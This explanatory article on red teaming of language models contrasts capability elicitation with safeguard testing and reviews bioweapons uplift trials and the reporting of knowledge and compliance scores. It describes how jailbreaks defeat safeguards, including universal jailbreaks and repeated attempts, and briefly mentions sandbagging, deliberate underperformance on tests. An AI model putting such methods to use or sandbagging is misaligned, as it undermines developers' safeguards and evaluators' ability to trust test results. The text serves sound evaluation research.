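# Red Teaming for Dangerous Capabilities and Red Teaming of Safeguards

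## Two kinds of test that share the name red teaming

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as an adversary. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual worry is that someone might misuse the model to get help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or another serious crime. AI companies red-team their models before releasing them, and some governments run their own tests. The results inform safety reports, release decisions and arguments about regulation.

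The term "red teaming" covers two different tests. Capability elicitation draws out the best performance a model can give on a task, with refusals and filters out of the way. Safeguard testing tries to make a protected model or product give help that its developer wants it to withhold. One result doesn't determine the other, since a model with expert-level knowledge of pathogens may have protections that nobody manages to defeat, and a model with almost no such knowledge may answer every question it is asked. Hearing only that a company "red-teamed" its model therefore tells a reader very little about how dangerous the model is or how well it is guarded.

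| | Capability elicitation | Safeguard testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could a determined user do with this model if nothing held it back? | Can people who set out to defeat the protections get the forbidden help? |
| Version of the model | One without refusals or filters | The protected model, ideally the whole product as users meet it |
| Who plays the adversary | Specialists in the dangerous field, such as virologists or security researchers; sometimes novices | Specialists in attacking AI models, bounty hunters, automated attack programs |
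| What counts as a result | Task scores, expert ratings, how much better people do with the model than without it | How often the protections failed, how much effort that took, how severe the resulting help was |
| Decision it informs | Whether the model needs stronger protections, and against what | Whether the protections are good enough for release, and what to repair |

Industry documents make this distinction, usually under other names. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, separates "maximal capability evaluations" from "safeguard evaluations". In maximal capability evaluations, testers look for the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities after instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow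 requests, and before the developer adds guardrails. They may use any tool that suits the attacker they have in mind, including further training. Safeguard evaluations come later, and testers rely mostly on how they word their requests. Developers should repeat safeguard evaluations whenever they retrain the model, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system.

Asking what a model could do if nothing held it back leaves open who is using it. The Forum cautions that capability testers should picture a particular attacker, such as a thief who has the model's parameters but little computing power to retrain it, rather than assume one with unlimited resources.

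Capability results matter most at what developers call capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said in advance that it will require stronger protections. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A capability test can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that the protections work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report on how companies run these tests, excludes the effectiveness of new safeguards from its scope.

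*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, gives separate guidance for testing safeguards. Under its procedure, a developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which actors they must guard against, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they suffice, plans how to recheck them over time, and then judges whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence can include red-team attacks, automated robustness tests and results from fixed sets of harmful requests.

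### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

Safeguards are layers of measures meant to stop misuse. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to recognise and decline malicious requests. The next layer may be classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen requests, answers or the model's internal activity and block what they flag as harmful. Account checks, monitoring and bans form the outer layers.

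The outer layers change what a realistic attack looks like. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can patch its model or ban a user, so an attack that needs unlimited, undisguised attempts may succeed in a laboratory but fail against the deployed product. It also recommends testing each safeguard alone as well as in combination, because a strong safeguard can hide flaws in a weak one.

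A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models, distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which unblock a single task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all tasks of a forbidden kind. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start over for each task.

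Testers often summarize their findings as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the safeguards failed. That rate depends heavily on what they count as failure. If one team requires working malware and another counts any reply that is not a refusal, their rates can hardly be compared.

The natural subject for capability elicitation is a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist but not to refuse harmful requests. Elicitation needs the assistant training because a model fresh out of its first stage of training can only continue text. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that such models are harder to use and generally do not show everything they could do. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "low-refusal models" and mentions that developers may also train them further in the dangerous subject.

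Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift studies typically measure it with a controlled trial. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group has an AI model and the other has only web search. Both groups attempt steps of a laboratory protocol, and the difference in their performance indicates the added risk. Without the web-search group, researchers could not tell whether the model made people more capable of causing harm or was just a more convenient way to get the same results.

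### How one name came to cover both

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". In computer security, it came to mean exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular network or building. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traces this history in an early-2025 account of a workshop on AI testing. CSET observes that the practice is fairly mature in computer security but much less clearly defined in AI.

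The two kinds of test plausibly share a name partly because people borrowed the term from computer security and used it for both jobs. A company that hires hackers to attack its customer database already knows what the database contains, so it only needs to find out whether they can get in. With a language model, the capabilities behind the safeguards are also unknown, so testers have to find out both what the model can do and whether outsiders can make it do so.

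The testing of GPT-4 is an example. OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, more than 50 experts took part. They tested an early version with minimal safety measures and later versions with protections still under development. Some of the work was clearly about capability. To see whether GPT-4 could help someone seeking unconventional weapons, testers tried a set of questions on the model and on ordinary search engines. They found that research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, but that many of its answers were too vague, impractical or wrong to be useful. OpenAI noted that this group had assessed what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it for weapons.

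The same document shows answers from the early version beside refusals from the launch version, which is evidence about safeguards, though OpenAI picked the examples by hand. In footnotes, OpenAI acknowledged that it used "red team" more loosely than people in computer security do, and said it was working towards clearer terms, "especially to avoid false assurances". It kept the loose term in the meantime, partly because it had already used that term with its collaborators.

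In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* said that the term lacked a clear definition, then offered a single definition that covered the search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Its case studies are more helpful. Microsoft first had more than 20 of its specialists explore the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's own protections, to learn what could go wrong. Then more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with protections in place. The second group worked from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, and Microsoft concluded that it needed both exercises.

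In Anthropic's case study, the company spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with biosecurity experts, who assessed how far its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model so that they could get past its refusals and find out what it could do. Their successes were therefore not a measurement of the safeguards, especially since they worked through a special interface without the monitoring that covered the public product.

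Official usage also covered both kinds of test. In February 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described red-teaming in a single sentence as experts spending time with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards. The same year, OpenAI asked one pool of testers both to explore what GPT-4o could do and to stress-test its protections, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. Anthropic's 2026 card still uses "red teaming" both for experts probing weapons-related ability and for attacks on safeguards.

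The term shows signs of drifting towards its narrower meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses red-teaming mainly as a way to test robustness, or how well a system holds up under attack. It reports that human experts and attack programs can still consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. Wang and colleagues at least give one of the two kinds of test its own name, "safeguard red teaming". But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus in the field on scope, structure or assessment criteria.

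At a CSET workshop in December 2024, people from universities, government and industry mostly agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though a minority of practitioners dispute this. Participants also acknowledged that the field had no best practices. CSET found the boundary between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear, since people often use the terms interchangeably.

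CSET also objected to readers treating the outcome as a guarantee. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. This applies to both tests. If testers can't get a model to do something, that is weak evidence that the model is unable to do it, and if they can't get past the filters, that is weak evidence that the filters are strong. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard and how competently the testers tried.

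One of CSET's proposals deals directly with the mixing of the two tests. When the purpose of an exercise is to test a model's guardrails, CSET suggests, perhaps it should always include an unguarded version for comparison. Suppose testers set 20 harmful tasks. The unguarded model completes 12 of them. The guarded one, under attack, completes 3 of those same 12. The safeguards then stopped 9 of the 12 tasks that the model could do, or 75%. Someone who had tested only the guarded version would have counted 17 failures in 20 and reported 85%, giving the safeguards credit for eight tasks that were beyond the model anyway. (The sum assumes that the unguarded test was a good one. If the testers elicited badly, some of those eight tasks may have been within reach after all.)

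### Four misreadings

Most of the trouble comes from mistaking a result of one test for a result of the other. This happens in four main ways, and the resulting errors do not all go in the same direction.

A capability test on an ordinary model that still has its refusals understates risk when the scorer marks each refusal as a wrong answer and readers take the low score for inability. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 30 of 100 virology questions correctly and declines the other 70 would be recorded as scoring 30%. The Frontier Model Forum lists refusals among the things testers should rule out before they trust a low score, along with "sandbagging", a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. It prefers low-refusal models because refusals can hide abilities that even attackers with modest resources could reach with a jailbreak or some simple retraining.

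Safeguard testers can make a related mistake by choosing tasks that are too hard for the model. When attackers fail, the testers credit the safeguards and overstate their robustness, although the model could not have done the task even without them. For example, fifty attackers might spend a week failing to get a working browser exploit out of a small model, and its developer might credit the classifier, even though the model could not write one without it. The mistake becomes dangerous if the developer later relies on this result when putting the same classifier in front of a much more capable model. Besides using CSET's comparison with an unguarded version, testers can choose tasks that the model is able to do, as Anthropic did for its cyber tests in 2026.

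A safeguard test overstates risk if it counts every answered request as dangerous help. For example, testers might log a successful bioweapons attack when a jailbroken model lists the symptoms of smallpox, which are also in encyclopedias. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are against the misuse that matters. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) includes Anthropic's remark that one alarming output in isolation is not enough to cause real-world harm, but practice has been slow to change. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports that they rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. GPT-4's weapons testers did make such a comparison. Stopping at the first bad answer can also understate risk, because the testers never learn whether a persistent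 user could have turned it into something usable.

The remaining error is to treat an unrestricted model's score as a measure of what the public can obtain. For example, a helpful-only model might complete 80% of a set of hacking exercises, and a news report might then claim that anyone with a subscription can do the same. If the safeguards on the public product hold, this overstates the risk, possibly by a great deal. In *FUSE*, a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that knowledge alone is a poor proxy for risk, because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it.

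But the headline may sometimes be right. The Frontier Model Forum argued in April 2025 for testing low-refusal models on the grounds that motivated attackers could plausibly reach similar abilities, at least until jailbreaks became significantly harder. If they can, or if someone has stolen the model's parameters, the unrestricted score may be a fair guide to what an attacker gets. Only a test of the safeguards, which the 80% score does not measure, can settle which case applies to a given product.

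## Bioweapons uplift studies with and without refusals

A high score on virology questions shows that a model can answer them correctly, but an attacker would still have to turn the answers into a plan or laboratory work. Uplift trials test whether models help people do this, and the results depend heavily on whether the participants' models could refuse to help.

Three trials found no statistically significant difference in their main results. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described a "red-team study" that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in January 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a trial of GPT-4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues,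 2026) reported a much longer trial in a real laboratory.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 teams of three | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | 153 people with little or no laboratory experience |
| Work | Write a plan for a biological attack | Answer five questions about making a biological weapon | Carry out five laboratory procedures |
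| Time | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Up to five hours | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | Two unnamed chatbots of summer 2023 | GPT-4 | Models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Could the models refuse? | Yes | Yes for the students, no for the biologists | Classifiers off; no mention of removing refusal training |

### RAND's attack-planning teams

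RAND's twelve main teams worked on four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot, LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models. It also gave them a short introduction to using a chatbot, with some guidance on jailbreaking.

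Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. RAND reasoned that an attack fails if either half of the plan fails, so it combined the two marks by taking the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3 overall, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30, so the chatbot teams' plans were slightly worse on average. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 64% of the time, and researchers usually require a figure below 5%. No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

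Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the language models then available, but the models they tested could refuse to answer. This is a serious problem for the LLM A results, which are weak evidence of what the model knew. In the chat logs, LLM A declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. RAND thought this would probably explain why their scores were so close to those of the internet-only teams. One team called the model "really hard to jailbreak".

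LLM B gives RAND's conclusion more support. It answered questions about biological attacks more readily, and one team reported that it could "easily get around its safeguards". Its teams still scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, although that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.25). Several of them complained about having to check its answers. But the safeguards slowed these teams down too, so their results don't separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards.

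After noticing that teams were struggling to get useful help, RAND added a team of people skilled at jailbreaking. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Judging by the chat logs, the team did well mainly because it read the scientific literature carefully, and its jailbreaking skill made no apparent difference, so its score is weak evidence that refusals had held the other teams back. The score may also be too high, because only four experts marked the team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average.

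Two further teams, with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, had the lowest and third-lowest scores. RAND inferred that a team's membership mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. That is also a reason to be careful about the main comparison, because with so few teams, one unusually good or bad team could move an average by more than the effect RAND was looking for.

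In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had tested only planning but overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh also criticised RAND for not naming the two models. RAND had withheld the names so that individual examples would not mislead readers about a particular model's risk, but this also stopped outsiders from checking how strong the models' safeguards were.

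### OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI ran its trial partly to avoid the problem of refusals. It gave 25 biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. It considered this version too sensitive to give to students, so 25 students got the standard GPT-4, which could refuse. Another 25 biologists and 25 students had only the internet.

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks covering the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the tasks.

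Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students, perhaps partly because GPT-4 writes at length and people searching the web don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or led to more innovative answers. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

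Most of the argument over the study was about that correction. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level should produce about one false positive even when there are no real effects, so statisticians often require stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many. This also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Walsh recounts that critics questioned whether the correction was appropriate at all.

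I think the critics had a point, although dropping the correction wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous. A gain of 0.88 on a ten-point scale is small, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large a gain would matter. OpenAI still thought the unrestricted GPT-4 might improve experts' access to dangerous information, and it warned that public versions might not give the same benefit.

The trial doesn't show that refusals caused the difference between the biologists' 0.88 and the students' 0.25. The biologists also knew far more biology and asked more detailed questions, and the research version differed from the standard one in other ways, such as giving longer lists and more numbers. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups because its students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

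It isn't clear how often refusals hindered participants. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for both refusals and technical errors, the gap was much smaller, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 biologist responses. The students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round the safeguards. OpenAI would have needed a third group, of students using the unrestricted version, to measure how much this hindered them.

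### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

Hong and colleagues tested whether a model would help people do laboratory work themselves. Between June and August 2025, their participants, most of them undergraduates, attempted five procedures in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Three of these made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they resemble reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials throughout.

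Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The second group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. The group gained access to GPT-5 during the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

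The models ran without safety classifiers. Nothing in the paper indicates that they were helpful-only versions, so they may well have kept their refusal training. I doubt this mattered much, because the work involved harmless cells and viruses, which the models had little reason to refuse to help with, and the difficulties Hong and colleagues describe are mostly inaccurate answers and unskilled prompting. Still, the study did not test how the models would respond to someone who asked openly for help with a weapon.

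Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with models cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter of what they would otherwise be, or more than doubling them.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so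 I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. When they divided the tasks into smaller steps, people with access to language models were ahead at 21 of 22. This suggests that language models helped people get started and make progress, even when they didn't finish.

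Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What a null result means

A null result is a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than a finding that there is no difference. In an uplift trial, the design determines what a null result is evidence for.

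With refusals on, a null result doesn't separate the effects of the model's ability, its safeguards and the participants' skill at getting round them. Suppose one of RAND's chatbots could have added two points to a plan's score if it had answered everything, but its refusals blocked nine-tenths of that help, so its teams gained only 0.2 points. RAND estimated that its trial could detect a change of about one point, and that it would need roughly ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22. The result would therefore have looked the same as if the chatbot had known nothing useful.

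A trial with safeguards on is still useful for measuring what people with a given amount of skill could get out of the public product. RAND's trial is reasonable evidence that its two chatbots would not have turned those teams' poor plans into good ones, since that would have taken a gain of more than three points, well above the smallest gain the trial could detect. But a better jailbreak could change what people can get out of the product as soon as it was published, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

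Turning refusals off removes two of the explanations for a null result, but a study can still miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Only about 6% finished, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. If models had truly doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

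Better training might also have helped participants get more out of the same models. All participants had a four-hour introduction to language models before the trial, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

The last problem is that a null result applies only to the models in the trial, and newer ones may be better at the things those models got wrong. In 2025 the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences for the cloning task. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since reduced such errors, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

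Positive results are also easier to interpret when you know whether the model could refuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems and left the models' safeguards on. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Because the models could refuse, the result shows both that they had useful knowledge and that ordinary users could get it from them.

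Refusals therefore don't have to produce a null result, but I am less sure what the study shows about the strength of the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards. That figure includes anyone who didn't mention a problem, and some of them may never have triggered a refusal, since they were answering test questions rather than asking for a weapon.

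Some of the same models appear in both 2026 trials, so refusals can't explain why one found a large benefit and the other didn't. The more obvious explanation is that the trials tested different kinds of work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, makes a similar comparison. It contrasts a British government study, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with the laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on completing the work.

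With refusals off, a positive result shows that the model has the ability but not whether the public can access it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers had people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They tested a model before its release and confirmed a material benefit only for radiological plans. They used the findings to decide on protections and release, but say that the findings do not describe how the deployed model behaves.

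### Should uplift be the main measure?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, the 2026 paper that criticised red teams for stopping at the first harmful answer, argues that harmful uplift should become a core measure of AI safety. It faults benchmarks for leaving out the person using the model. It also recommends that every trial include a third group in which the model works alone. Zhang and colleagues included such a group and found that models alone often outperformed the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not drawing on the models' full abilities.

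Because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying. If a trial finds no significant difference, the paper recommends an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect of that size.

This makes the laboratory trial more informative than its headline result. The paper's example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement. Hong and colleagues can rule that out for their participants and models, because their interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62, but they can't rule out a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift is acceptable, and there is no agreement on that.

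Not everyone who runs these trials wants more statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which drew on a small pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It argues for describing how AI changes what people do instead. The step-by-step results from Cambridge show why that is useful. But I find the premise hard to reconcile with companies' capability thresholds, which require someone to decide whether a model has crossed them.

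A more practical objection is that these trials are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* concedes that they can take months while models advance from week to week. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. RAND's null result dated from summer 2023. By December 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) were arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They relied on examples rather than a new controlled trial, so their paper doesn't overturn the earlier experiment, but it does show how little that experiment could settle about the models of 2025.

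The proposed remedy is to forecast uplift from benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to collect than human trials are to run. Researchers would use past trials to work out how scores relate to uplift, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast looked worrying. Companies could then keep human trials for their most important models, such as Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic ran uplift trials in 2026.

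I am sceptical that forecasting uplift can work yet. The mid-2025 models did very well on biology benchmarks but made no clear difference to who finished the core sequence in the laboratory, so a forecast would have to predict physical work from scores that seem to track it poorly. There is also very little past data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine earlier evaluations, four of which have no published uplift figure. The figures vary even for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's trials of drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, and 1.5 in another.

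## Knowledge, compliance and answer quality measured separately

A model can have dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, therefore measured knowledge and compliance separately for four leading models of the time. In their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, they argue that companies should report tests both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation").

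### Four models with two scores each

FAR.AI had no access to unrestricted versions of the models, so it needed questions about dangerous chemistry that the ordinary versions would answer. It used the roughly 400 chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and kept sensitive material out. A high score therefore suggests dangerous knowledge without proving it. The four models hardly ever refused the chemistry questions.

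To measure compliance, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the chemistry questions as open-ended requests, like those a person trying to make a chemical weapon might send. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, sent them to each model, and had an automated grader judge whether the model complied.

| Model | Score on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Result with limits of 60% and 20% |
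|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Over both limits |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Over the knowledge limit only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Under both limits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Under both limits |

The limits in the last column are illustrative. FAR.AI's own summary of the work, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls them arbitrary. Under these limits, OpenAI would have to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before releasing it at all. It could offer o1 through its own servers if it protected the model's parameters from theft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would raise the least concern.

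Either the knowledge score or the compliance score alone would group very different models together. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with several times as many requests. o1 complied about as rarely as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it scored at least 25 points higher on the chemistry questions, so anyone who got past its refusals would reach a model with more chemistry knowledge.

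The groups depend on the limits chosen. Bowen and colleagues also tried a knowledge limit of 80%, which all four models pass. With that limit, GPT-4o's compliance is a reason to worry about OpenAI's future models but not to hold back the current one. The compliance scores are also imprecise because they come from only 39 requests. A model that complied with five of them would score 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 27%. Any of the three low scorers could therefore have a true compliance rate above the 20% limit, although chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's much higher score.

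The paper is too generous in suggesting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It describes its knowledge scores as lower bounds, and Claude was only five points under a limit that nobody had derived from an assessment of risk. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the paper's method now matters more than its conclusions about them.

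FAR.AI's compliance test used 39 plain requests and no jailbreaks. The examples in the paper's appendix are single sentences that openly ask for help with poisons, nerve agents or explosives. The scores therefore provide very little evidence of how well the models would resist someone trying to defeat their safeguards. For the same reason, o1's low score supports releasing it less strongly than it appears to in the table.

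Even plain requests can give a misleading result if testers send each one only once. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and by then old open-weight model. With one attempt per request, their strictest grader found no successes. With 100 attempts, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while one researcher's informal check by hand found at least one for about 42%.

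Small failure rates matter because attempts can be repeated. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about a 60% chance over 90 attempts.

### What companies reported

FAR.AI also surveyed AI companies' published reports of their own tests and found that few gave results for models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so in detail for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often they still refused, and it gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said that it refused more often than its predecessors but gave no refusal rate.

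The developers of open-weight models reported less. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, stating that it had detected no meaningful uplift, and did not say whether the tested version had safeguards. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Alibaba published a brief check of refusals for its Qwen models, and DeepSeek published no safety tests. Outside testers mostly worked with versions that had safeguards, perhaps because companies gave them no other versions.

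Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies report what the unrestricted model can do, how often the protected model refuses dangerous requests, and how well its protections withstand attack. At a minimum, they want companies to say publicly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Companies would share fuller results confidentially with government testing bodies and give them access to the unrestricted models. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, current when they wrote, included a request to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

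They would require the refusal tests even for a model with no dangerous knowledge, because the same safeguards may later be needed for a more capable one. This makes sense for refusals, which testers can count whether or not the model knows the answer, but less sense for attacks that testers judge by how useful the resulting help is, because such a model couldn't give useful help.

One objection to running both tests is that either could be enough to call a model safe, by showing that it lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues answer that the results should also help people plan. Someone who knows only that o1 refuses well doesn't know how much harm would follow if a new jailbreak appeared. Building an unrestricted model for testing also creates a security risk, because the model could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues think companies can manage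 this risk with strict access controls.

Reporting has improved since, but unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. It used the 28 criteria of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard whose criteria include stating which safeguards were active during each test. None of the three reports fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or said what results would have changed the company's conclusions. The standard covers only benchmarks, so a company could meet every criterion without mentioning attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic has since reported both kinds of test in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

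### When a model answers but doesn't help

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on open-weight models, multiplies a model's knowledge and compliance scores to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". Multiplying the midpoints of the earlier scores gives about 0.36 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for o1 and 0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results for o1 and Gemini are similar because both models usually refuse. Readers still need to see both scores, because if a jailbreak raised compliance to 100%, o1 would rise to about 0.73 and Gemini only to 0.45.

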